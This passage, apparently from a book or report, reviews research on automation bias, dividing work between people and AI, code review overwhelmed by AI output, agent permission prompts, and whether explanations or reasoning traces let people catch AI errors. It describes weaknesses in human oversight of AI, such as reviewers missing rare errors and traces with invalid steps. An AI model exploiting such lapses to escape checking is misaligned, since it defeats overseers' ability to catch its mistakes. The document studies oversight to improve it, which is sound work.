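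Suppose a tool gives two defendants a 50 per cent risk of missing court, and a judge puts both at 10 per cent. The judge knows that the first defendant, a woman, missed her earlier hearings because she was in hospital. The judge's estimate for the second, a man, is based only on his polite manner. If the correct estimates are 10 per cent for the woman and 50 per cent for the man, a judge who always averages the tool's estimate with their own will arrive at 30 per cent for both.

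That judge gives the tool too much weight in the woman's case and too little in the man's. A different constant weight would not solve the problem. If the judge moved four-fifths of the way towards the tool's estimate, both of the judge's estimates would be 42 per cent, which is 8 points too low for the man and 32 points too high for the woman. To get both right, the judge has to follow the tool unless they have information it lacks.

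This helps to reconcile two sets of findings that seem to conflict. The radiologists, physicians and fact-checkers gave advice too little weight on average. In other experiments, people adopted an algorithm's mistakes even when they could have seen the right answer, and psychologists have documented automation bias in many settings. But people who give advice too little weight on average can still rely on it too much in particular cases. The radiologists under-used the AI when it was confident, and it misled them when it was uncertain. People whose reliance hardly varies from case to case will rely too much on some recommendations and too little on others. Which error is more common in an experiment depends on how good the advice is and what the participants know.

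People can adjust how much they rely on advice when they know where they need help, as the students did with hard images in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. The radiologists and physicians had a harder task, because they had to work out how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own, and they could not tell that from a prediction of 30 per cent.

### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

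If experts combine evidence badly, an institution may do better by not asking them to. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The AI would handle cases where its predictions have high confidence, and radiologists would take many of the uncertain ones.

How many cases should go to radiologists depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For lung opacities, if a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases, because a radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in about 51 per cent of cases, mostly without the AI. Radiologists who combined evidence correctly should instead see the AI's prediction in most cases when misses are costly. Dividing cases between radiologists and the AI therefore makes sense only as long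 as training or better design doesn't correct the mistakes radiologists make in combining evidence.

The fact-checking study tested this kind of arrangement directly in a second stage, with about 2,000 new participants.

| Who decided | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's figure | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's figure | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its figure | 74.7% |
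| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its figure | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one. Once the AI had handled the cases in which it was confident, showing people its figure for the rest made no significant difference. But if an institution must have a person make every decision, that person should see the AI's advice, which raised people's accuracy by more than three percentage points.

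The best arrangement beat the AI alone by only 1.6 points, and this advantage may not last. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people would still receive some of the statements but would add almost nothing to overall accuracy. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's figures as they did to GPT-4o's. The statements came from Wikipedia, so participants rarely had the kind of private knowledge a doctor has about a patient.

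The radiology result has limits too. The calculation considers one condition at a time, but a patient may have several. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew they were receiving only the difficult cases. Both studies deal with classification, and Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues leave open whether people should also work separately from AI that generates text.

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence also depends on that confidence being a good guide to where a person could help. It was a good guide on average for the X-rays and the Wikipedia statements. But an algorithm's confidence can't reflect a fact it never received. The woman with the hospital stay has a score of 5 out of 6 for missing court, and a system that automated its clearest predictions might decide her case without anyone learning about the hospital stay.

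## Attention, workload and deference to machines

Experts can combine advice with their own evidence only if they look at that evidence. A radiologist who accepts the software's label without examining the image adds nothing to the decision. This lack of checking, called *automation bias*, can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice or to miss problems it fails to flag.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

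Suppose software marks suspected bleeds on brain scans. If it marks a harmless shadow and the radiologist reports a bleed without checking, psychologists call that a *commission error*. If it leaves a real bleed unmarked and the radiologist misses it too, they call that an *omission error*. Radiologists working alone also miss bleeds, so researchers can attribute to the software only the misses that a radiologist would otherwise have caught. *Complacency* means lax monitoring, which can lead to either error, though a complacent radiologist may make no mistakes on a day when the software makes none.

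Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

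Students with a computer aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, while students without the aid missed 3 per cent of them. Those with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

The aid still improved performance overall. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka gives averages of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it. The aid alone was right on 88 events, so the students' supervision added less than one correct response in 100. The scores imply that students responded correctly to between five and six of the aid's 12 errors, but incorrectly to about five of the 88 events it got right.

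On average, these students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, Aviation Today reported. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing signs that had not been there. An institution therefore can't rely on reviewers' accounts of what they checked.

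A pilot who obeys a false alarm may not have looked at the other instruments, may have looked without registering the readings, or may have registered them and explained them away. An instruction to check the instruments would help only the pilots who had not looked.

### How reliability breeds inattention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when monitoring competes with other work. In earlier experiments by Parasuraman and others, people whose only job was to watch an automated system caught most of its failures. Those who also did other tasks by hand missed many more, especially if the system's reliability was constant.

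Suppose a radiologist needs two minutes to check each label properly. If the software mislabels 10 per cent of scans, the radiologist finds an error about every 20 minutes. At 2 per cent, each error takes about 100 minutes of checking to find, and at 0.1 per cent it takes more than 33 hours. With other patients waiting, the radiologist starts to skip some checks. Usually nothing bad happens, because most labels are right, and a missed bleed may come to light much later or in another hospital. Skipping therefore seems safe, so the radiologist does it more often and misses the next wrong label.

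More accurate software can let more errors reach patients if radiologists respond by checking less. Suppose software mislabels 10 per cent of scans, a radiologist checks 90 per cent of them, and a check always catches a wrong label. In 1,000 scans, the software makes 100 errors and ten get through. The hospital then buys software that is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, and the radiologist gradually cuts back to checking 30 per cent of scans. The software now makes only 20 errors in 1,000 scans, but 14 get through.

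Checking less can be sensible when errors are rare, because the two minutes a radiologist spends checking one scan are unavailable for others. A check is worth making if the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the value of using that time elsewhere. But radiologists feel the shortage of time every day, while the harm falls on a patient they may never hear about again. Under pressure, they could easily check less than the hospital would want.

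People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they look at every case. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. After later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues attributed much of this effect to a change in response bias, meaning that people became more willing to answer that no target was there.

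This complicates the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that a radiologist would still catch 60 per cent of errors as the software improved. In practice, that share would probably fall as errors became rarer. The radiologist would also reject fewer correct labels, which would be a benefit. But a hospital that measured what share of errors its radiologists caught with poor software could not assume that they would catch the same share with better software.

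### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category, supposedly suggested by an AI, on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
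|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would classify about 71 per cent of the 40 mammograms correctly, roughly the same as the AI's 70 per cent. The inexperienced radiologists would classify about 62 per cent correctly. They were also more likely than the others to follow the AI when it overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

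The AI was not a real product, so *Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying the figures directly to clinics. The researchers also chose the error rate. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists some reason to trust the AI but were too few to show that it was reliable.

An experiment with real software found a smaller effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels that can burst. Each read the same 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

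The three inexperienced radiologists were the most affected. Without the software, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that these harmless structures were not aneurysms. With it, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The three moderately experienced radiologists changed less, and the change could have been due to chance. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 readings with or without the software.

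However, the inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the software. They found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital that hid the marks from its trainees would spare some patients an unnecessary scan but miss aneurysms in others.

All three groups also worked faster with the software. The most experienced radiologists took 118 seconds per scan instead of 154, with no significant change in how they rated the false marks, so faster reading does not prove careless reading. But the researchers chose scans for the software's false alarms and correct findings, so the study lacked the missed findings needed to test this properly.

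Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested how readers perform when AI fails to mark a cancer, in a pilot study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* in July 2026. Ten professional mammogram readers examined cases without AI, then with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without it to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed they fixed their gaze slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods in those cases when using the tool.

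But readers did better with the AI when it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39 per cent of those women, compared with 21 per cent without it. This is the opposite of what happened to the inexperienced radiologists in Munich. One possible reason is that readers recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round, which would reduce both false alarms and detection of unmarked cancers. Every reader worked without the AI first, so the study can't fully separate the AI's effect from other changes between the rounds.

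### Whether people defer more to a machine

These radiologists might have followed a colleague's suggestion just as readily. Two recent experiments tested this using the same method as Logg and her colleagues, giving people identical advice and changing only its stated source.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI. The teacher then gave their own mark. The mark they saw was either too harsh, because four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, or too lenient, because only one was correct and the work deserved 2.

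Many teachers corrected only part of the error, whichever label they saw. Their marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent.

For lenient marks, the remaining gap was about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points here too. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, the difference between the label's effects on harsh and lenient marks was statistically significant.

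The AI label had the clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities, or rated their own technological literacy highly. Among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap. Even so, the results give schools no reason to assume that the teachers most confident with technology will be the best at checking an AI.

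It is less clear why the label mattered. The researchers suggest that a harsh AI seemed competent and responsible, which made teachers more willing to leave its mark alone. But on average, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

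The list made the fair mark easier to work out than it is in real marking. Some teachers may still have disagreed with the benchmark, for example because they wanted to give partial credit. That could explain why errors remained under both labels, but not why more remained under the AI label, since the researchers assigned the labels at random.

A second experiment found no overall difference between the effects of human and AI advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Participants saw guidance that supposedly came from people or from an AI, and half of it was wrong. They agreed with the AI guidance on 48 faces and with the human guidance on 47, and their accuracy was almost the same in both groups.

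Participants agreed with correct guidance on about 30 of 40 faces and with incorrect guidance on about 17 of 40. They would have agreed with correct guidance more often even if they had ignored it, because most people can classify these faces better than chance. In earlier research, people without guidance were right about 67 per cent of the time, so their answers would match correct guidance on about 27 of 40 faces and incorrect guidance on about 13. The guidance therefore increased agreement by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. This suggests that participants could not tell good guidance from bad, although Pearson and colleagues conclude that they used it strategically. Participants' final accuracy of 66 per cent also shows no benefit from the guidance.

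Among people who received AI guidance, those who worried less about AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Trust in other people showed no such relationship among those who received human guidance. A favourable view of AI may make people check its advice less, but the finding is a correlation, and it appeared in only one of the study's two measures of attitudes to AI.

The two experiments suggest that people give too much weight to an answer they have already been given, and that an AI label adds to this only in some circumstances. Replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would therefore not remove the problem.

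### Warnings, training and accountability

Skitka tested several possible remedies on another 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with a co-pilot who helped monitor the instruments while doing arithmetic problems. Half of the groups saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The researchers also gave three kinds of training. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them.

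Only the lesson about the errors made a significant difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 among those told that they must check and 3.8 among those told that they could. It had no effect on omission errors. A false instruction gives a trained person something to check, but when the aid gives no prompt, the person has to keep watching everything.

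Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. The co-pilots had other work to do, as many second reviewers do, and people often make less effort when they share a task. Requiring a second signature on a decision may therefore help little if each person assumes that the other, or the software, has checked it properly.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though Skitka's result suggests that training can reduce commission errors, at least shortly after the lesson. She did not test whether students still remembered to check months later.

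Making people answerable for their decisions has also had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues held some pilots accountable in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Fear of blame can encourage people to follow the machine. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for anything the software marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. A mistake is easier to defend if the doctor followed the software than if they overrode it. Kim and colleagues also report a comment that AI findings unsettle the doctors who refer patients, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with the AI.

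### When output grows faster than review

Review becomes harder still when the number of cases rises faster than the number of reviewers. Software companies have experienced this since AI began writing much of their code. Before adding a change to shared code, programmers usually submit it as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve or reject.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to use AI to double their output. AI came to write about 90 per cent of pull requests, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were roughly twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per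 cent.

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number left unreviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Each reviewer was handling around 1.6 times as many pull requests as before.

Approvals without any comment also roughly doubled. Reviewers could have been approving changes without reading them carefully, or they could have read the code carefully and found nothing to criticise. Other measures suggest more attention, since pull requests written by AI received about 9 per cent more human comments than others and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The number of changes that developers later had to reverse or repair would be better evidence, because careless review should increase it.

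The pattern is less dramatic in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code for AI research on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. By mid-2026, 17 per cent of pull requests (proposed code changes) contained traceable signs of AI use. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such signs, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use.

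That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among the study's "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Some of the difference between them and other contributors already existed in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

Some developers want to stop relying on human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which includes interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes a debate between people who see human review as a bottleneck and people who want a person to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review code. According to the paper, a heavy workload can also lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review, which lets problems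 accumulate.

AI agents add even more decisions when they ask for permission as they work. A coding agent may ask its user before it changes a file, installs a program or runs a command. Its developer can count how often users agree, but a high approval rate, like an override rate, doesn't show how well they review the requests. A perfect reviewer and someone who rejects requests at random can have the same rate.

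A falling approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may be proposing worse actions while users pay no more attention than before. The rate also counts every request equally, although wrongly allowing an agent to read a file may do no harm and wrongly allowing it to delete a database could be disastrous. It also excludes actions that users have told the agent to take without asking.

The developer would learn more by counting rejections of harmful and harmless requests separately. Time spent on each request would also be a rough guide. An instant approval of a long, unfamiliar command is a bad sign, but a programmer may need only a second to recognise a harmless command. If nearly every request is harmless, users also face the same incentives as the radiologist with very accurate software. Asking for permission more often would then give them more chances to stop a harmful action,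 but also more practice at clicking "yes".

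## Explanations and fluent answers

Before clicking "yes", a programmer might want to know why the agent needs to run a command. Judges and doctors might also check advice more effectively if it came with reasons, so many researchers have built algorithms that explain their recommendations.

The argument for explanations has three premises. An explanation reveals the reasons behind a recommendation, people can recognise bad reasons, and when they do, they will reject the advice. If all three are true, explanations should help people tell good advice from bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example that fits this argument, in which software diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, giving a doctor good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

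### Whether explanations reveal the reasons

An explanation of an algorithm as simple as the PSA's points table can show how it reached its answer. For complex models, developers often produce an explanation afterwards, for example by fitting a simpler model that behaves similarly in similar cases. Fok and Weld point out that such explanations are approximations by definition, so they may misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

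Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on artificial school maths problems that let the researchers check the reasoning formally. On problems that needed deeper reasoning than the training examples, a correct answer did not guarantee valid steps. The researchers also trained some models on traces in which they had shuffled a tenth of the words in certain sentences. These models answered almost as accurately as models trained on intact traces, although none of the traces they wrote passed the check.

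Based on the study's results, a reviewer who rejected every answer with a faulty step would reject some correct answers. The study did not measure whether traces reflect what happens inside a model.

Fok and Weld think that, at least for a single decision, it matters less than people assume whether an explanation gives the real reasons. If someone guesses the answer to a maths problem and then writes out a proof, a reader can use the proof to check the answer, even though the person didn't use it to find the answer. A faithful list of a thousand numerical weights would be much less useful.

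### A flaw that people overlooked

A complete explanation can still fail to expose a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with a formula for pricing New York apartments. The formula added a fixed amount for each feature, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated prices, nearly all with help from the formula. The researchers showed some people the formula and others only its estimates. In most experiments they also varied whether the formula used two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded estimate for almost every apartment.

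The crucial apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it did not account for the small number of bedrooms, and the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to notice this, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, they stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who could not see it. The same happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices reduced to a tenth of their original level.

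People who saw the two-feature version of the formula understood it. They were the best at predicting what it would estimate for a new apartment. But on ordinary apartments, where copying its estimates would have made them more accurate, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the estimates of the eight-feature version. People who saw all eight features and their amounts had the most information but made the least accurate estimates of any group with a model.

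Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned roughly half of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those people, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. It also made no significant difference in the third experiment, in which participants priced every apartment themselves before they heard about the model. People apparently corrected the formula better when something made them look closely at the apartment.

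The researchers designed the odd apartment after reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued extra bathrooms, so someone looking for flaws in the formula could find this one. But the participants were trying to price an apartment, much as a judge tries to decide a case.

These results come from lay people, one pricing task and a few odd apartments. The researchers made up the apartment with three bathrooms, so it had no true price, although people without a model thought it was worth less than the model estimated. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula did not stay significantly closer to its estimate.

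### More agreement with right and wrong answers

People who do pay attention to an explanation may treat it as a reason to agree. In many earlier experiments, the algorithm was much more accurate than the participants, so this looked like a benefit. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions like those in American law school admission tests. The AI was correct on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions.

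About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone helped by the AI saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, coloured highlights marked the words that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument for the AI's answer, in the same style whether that answer was right or wrong.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they reached 89 per cent, which was also better than the AI alone. When they saw explanatory highlights as well, they reached 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either.

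For beer reviews and logic questions, though, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. Suppose an algorithm labels 1,000 reviews and gets 840 right. If an explanation makes people accept two percentage points more of the right labels, they get about 17 more reviews right. If it also makes them accept ten points more of the wrong labels, they get 16 more wrong. Overall accuracy barely changes, but people miss more of the errors they were supposed to catch, because the explanation mainly makes them less willing to override the algorithm.

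The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues note that most people working alone got these cases right, so participants may have spotted the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In the comments the researchers analysed, only 17 said they had done so, while 29 said they had used the explanations to skim the text faster. The researchers also tried showing the case for both answers when the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, because they still had to work out which of the doubtful answers were wrong.

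Other attempts to improve reliance have had equally mixed results. In the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, various interventions had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

A person has to read a review to judge whether a few highlighted words represent it fairly, so the explanation saves no work, and people may decide that checking it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) predicted that explanations would help if they made checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

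They tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path measurably reduced over-reliance in mazes 50 squares across, where finding the way out was slow but following a line was still fairly quick, but not in mazes 10 or 25 squares across. Another 170 people received the path as a long list of turns, such as "left, up, right". In the medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and they did no better than people with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the line but took much more work to check.

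People also checked more when they had more to gain, accepting fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice about effort, not an inevitable weakness of human thinking. This is consistent with the example of the radiologist who starts skipping checks because errors are rare.

In one small version of the experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that could detect its own illegal move could have searched for another path, and real systems can rarely detect where they have gone wrong.

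Fok and Weld, who also worked on the experiment with beer and book reviews, make a more general claim. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. What a person can verify depends on the question as well as the explanation:

| Recommendation | Explanation | What a person can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Exit B leads out of the maze | The path to B | The answer |
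| Exit B is the nearest exit | The path to B | Only that B is an exit |
| Einstein was born in Ulm | A sentence from a trusted source | The answer |
| This film review is positive | The words of praise in it | Only that it contains praise |
| This defendant will probably miss court | The factors behind the score | Only what is in the record |

A defendant's risk score is hard to judge because nobody can check a forecast before the event. The judge can confirm from the defendant's record that she missed two court dates, but this does not show whether she will come next time. The missed dates are also a plausible reason for a high score, so they don't raise suspicion. That may be why Green and Chen's participants did not do significantly better when they saw the factors behind a risk score than when they saw only the percentage.

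The list can still help expose a mistake in the data, such as the uncounted jail time in San Francisco. It might also prompt a judge to ask about the two missed dates, but the judge would have to find the answer elsewhere.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Explanations produced no clear gain of this kind in the other 24. Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, already knowing the results, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. One of the five successes has since come into question.

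### Answering what you know and copying the rest

In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people answered difficult questions with help from a language model, and together they did better than either did alone. Language models might seem ideal for helping people check answers, because their answers come with justifications and people can ask for details. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had contributed to people's success.

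In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found instead that, on questions that tested factual knowledge, people did best when they sent the model no messages. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

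The transcripts do not prove this, since hard questions would probably lead to longer conversations anyway. The pattern was also absent from questions about long stories that participants had no time to finish reading, where they could rarely have known the answer without help.

But the strategy could explain how people beat the model without evaluating any of its arguments. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, each with four options, and a model gets 70 per cent of any group of questions right. The person would score 55 if they guessed on the other 60, while the model would score 70. If they copied the model's answers on those 60 instead, they would score 82.

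The pair beats the model only because the person knew the answers to 12 questions that the model got wrong. Suppose a better model gets all 40 of the questions the person can answer right, along with 54 of the other 60. A person using the same strategy will score 94, the same as the model alone. The person misses all six errors because they have no answers of their own to compare with the model's. As models improve, more of their remaining errors are likely to be of this kind, and the person stops providing any oversight.

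Copying the model is still a sensible way to get answers. Fok and Weld argue that relying on an AI is appropriate whenever the AI is more likely to be right than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong. By that standard, the person should copy the model on all 60 questions. A reviewer who relies on an AI appropriately in this sense can therefore catch none of its errors.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

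Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiments, including a preliminary one in which 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, while people who could question it were right 69 per cent of the time. People who also saw its arguments for both possible answers were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

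In the main experiment, people had more time and could consult other sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read a detailed answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always correct. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a new estimate. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

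The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so copying all its suggestions would have scored 75 per cent. After about 16 hours of research each, participants scored 74 per cent without the suggestions and 73 per cent with them.

The research also made people more confident in the model's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose more when the model was right, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

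Many participants became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the model. That is good evidence only if their research would probably have uncovered a mistake. Suppose the research exposes one wrong answer in ten and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75 per cent sure of each answer should become only 77 per cent sure after finding nothing against it. Across all the wrong answers, including the exposed ones, their average confidence should fall to about 69 per cent.

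Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Their participants' task was also hard, because experts thought that only 39 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the truth. The experiment included only 12 wrong answers, so a few especially misleading topics could also have had a large effect.

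The experiment used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model would probably get fewer of these questions wrong, but we can't tell from this experiment whether people would find its remaining errors easier or harder to catch. Surgeons and lawyers might have done better than these participants on questions in their own field.

### Length, stated confidence and visible reasoning

People who can't check an answer may judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

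The researchers also compared people's confidence with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to an answer. People and models differed in how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, this difference shrank, and people also judged the models' overall accuracy more realistically.

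So people can tell good answers from bad ones by how much doubt the model expresses, but only if it is less confident when it is wrong. If it is confident and wrong, the same method will make the mistake sound more certain, and people may check it less, as the fact-checkers tended to when the AI was certain.

People can check a claim and still be confident in a wrong judgement. In an older study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims using a model's explanations, retrieved text or both. Their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. They were less confident with explanations than with retrieved text, whether their judgement was correct or incorrect.

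Reasoning traces give reviewers more to inspect, but a reviewer who judges the reasoning by its conclusion can't use it to check that conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) introduced errors into a model's reasoning and tested whether people noticed them. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. They were also poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers often fill in unstated steps themselves.

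The format of a model's reasoning also affects how well people find errors in it, though people may not prefer the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 people examined reasoning in several formats and were better at finding errors in a simple chain of thought than in the format they preferred.

Ratings of clarity are a poor guide to whether people can check an answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people rated the comprehensibility of four kinds of reasoning. Raw traces from DeepSeek's R1 model averaged 3.46, while the other kinds, which included summaries of the same traces, averaged between 4.27 and 4.56. A summary may be easier to follow because it leaves out the confusing parts, but those parts may contain the error.

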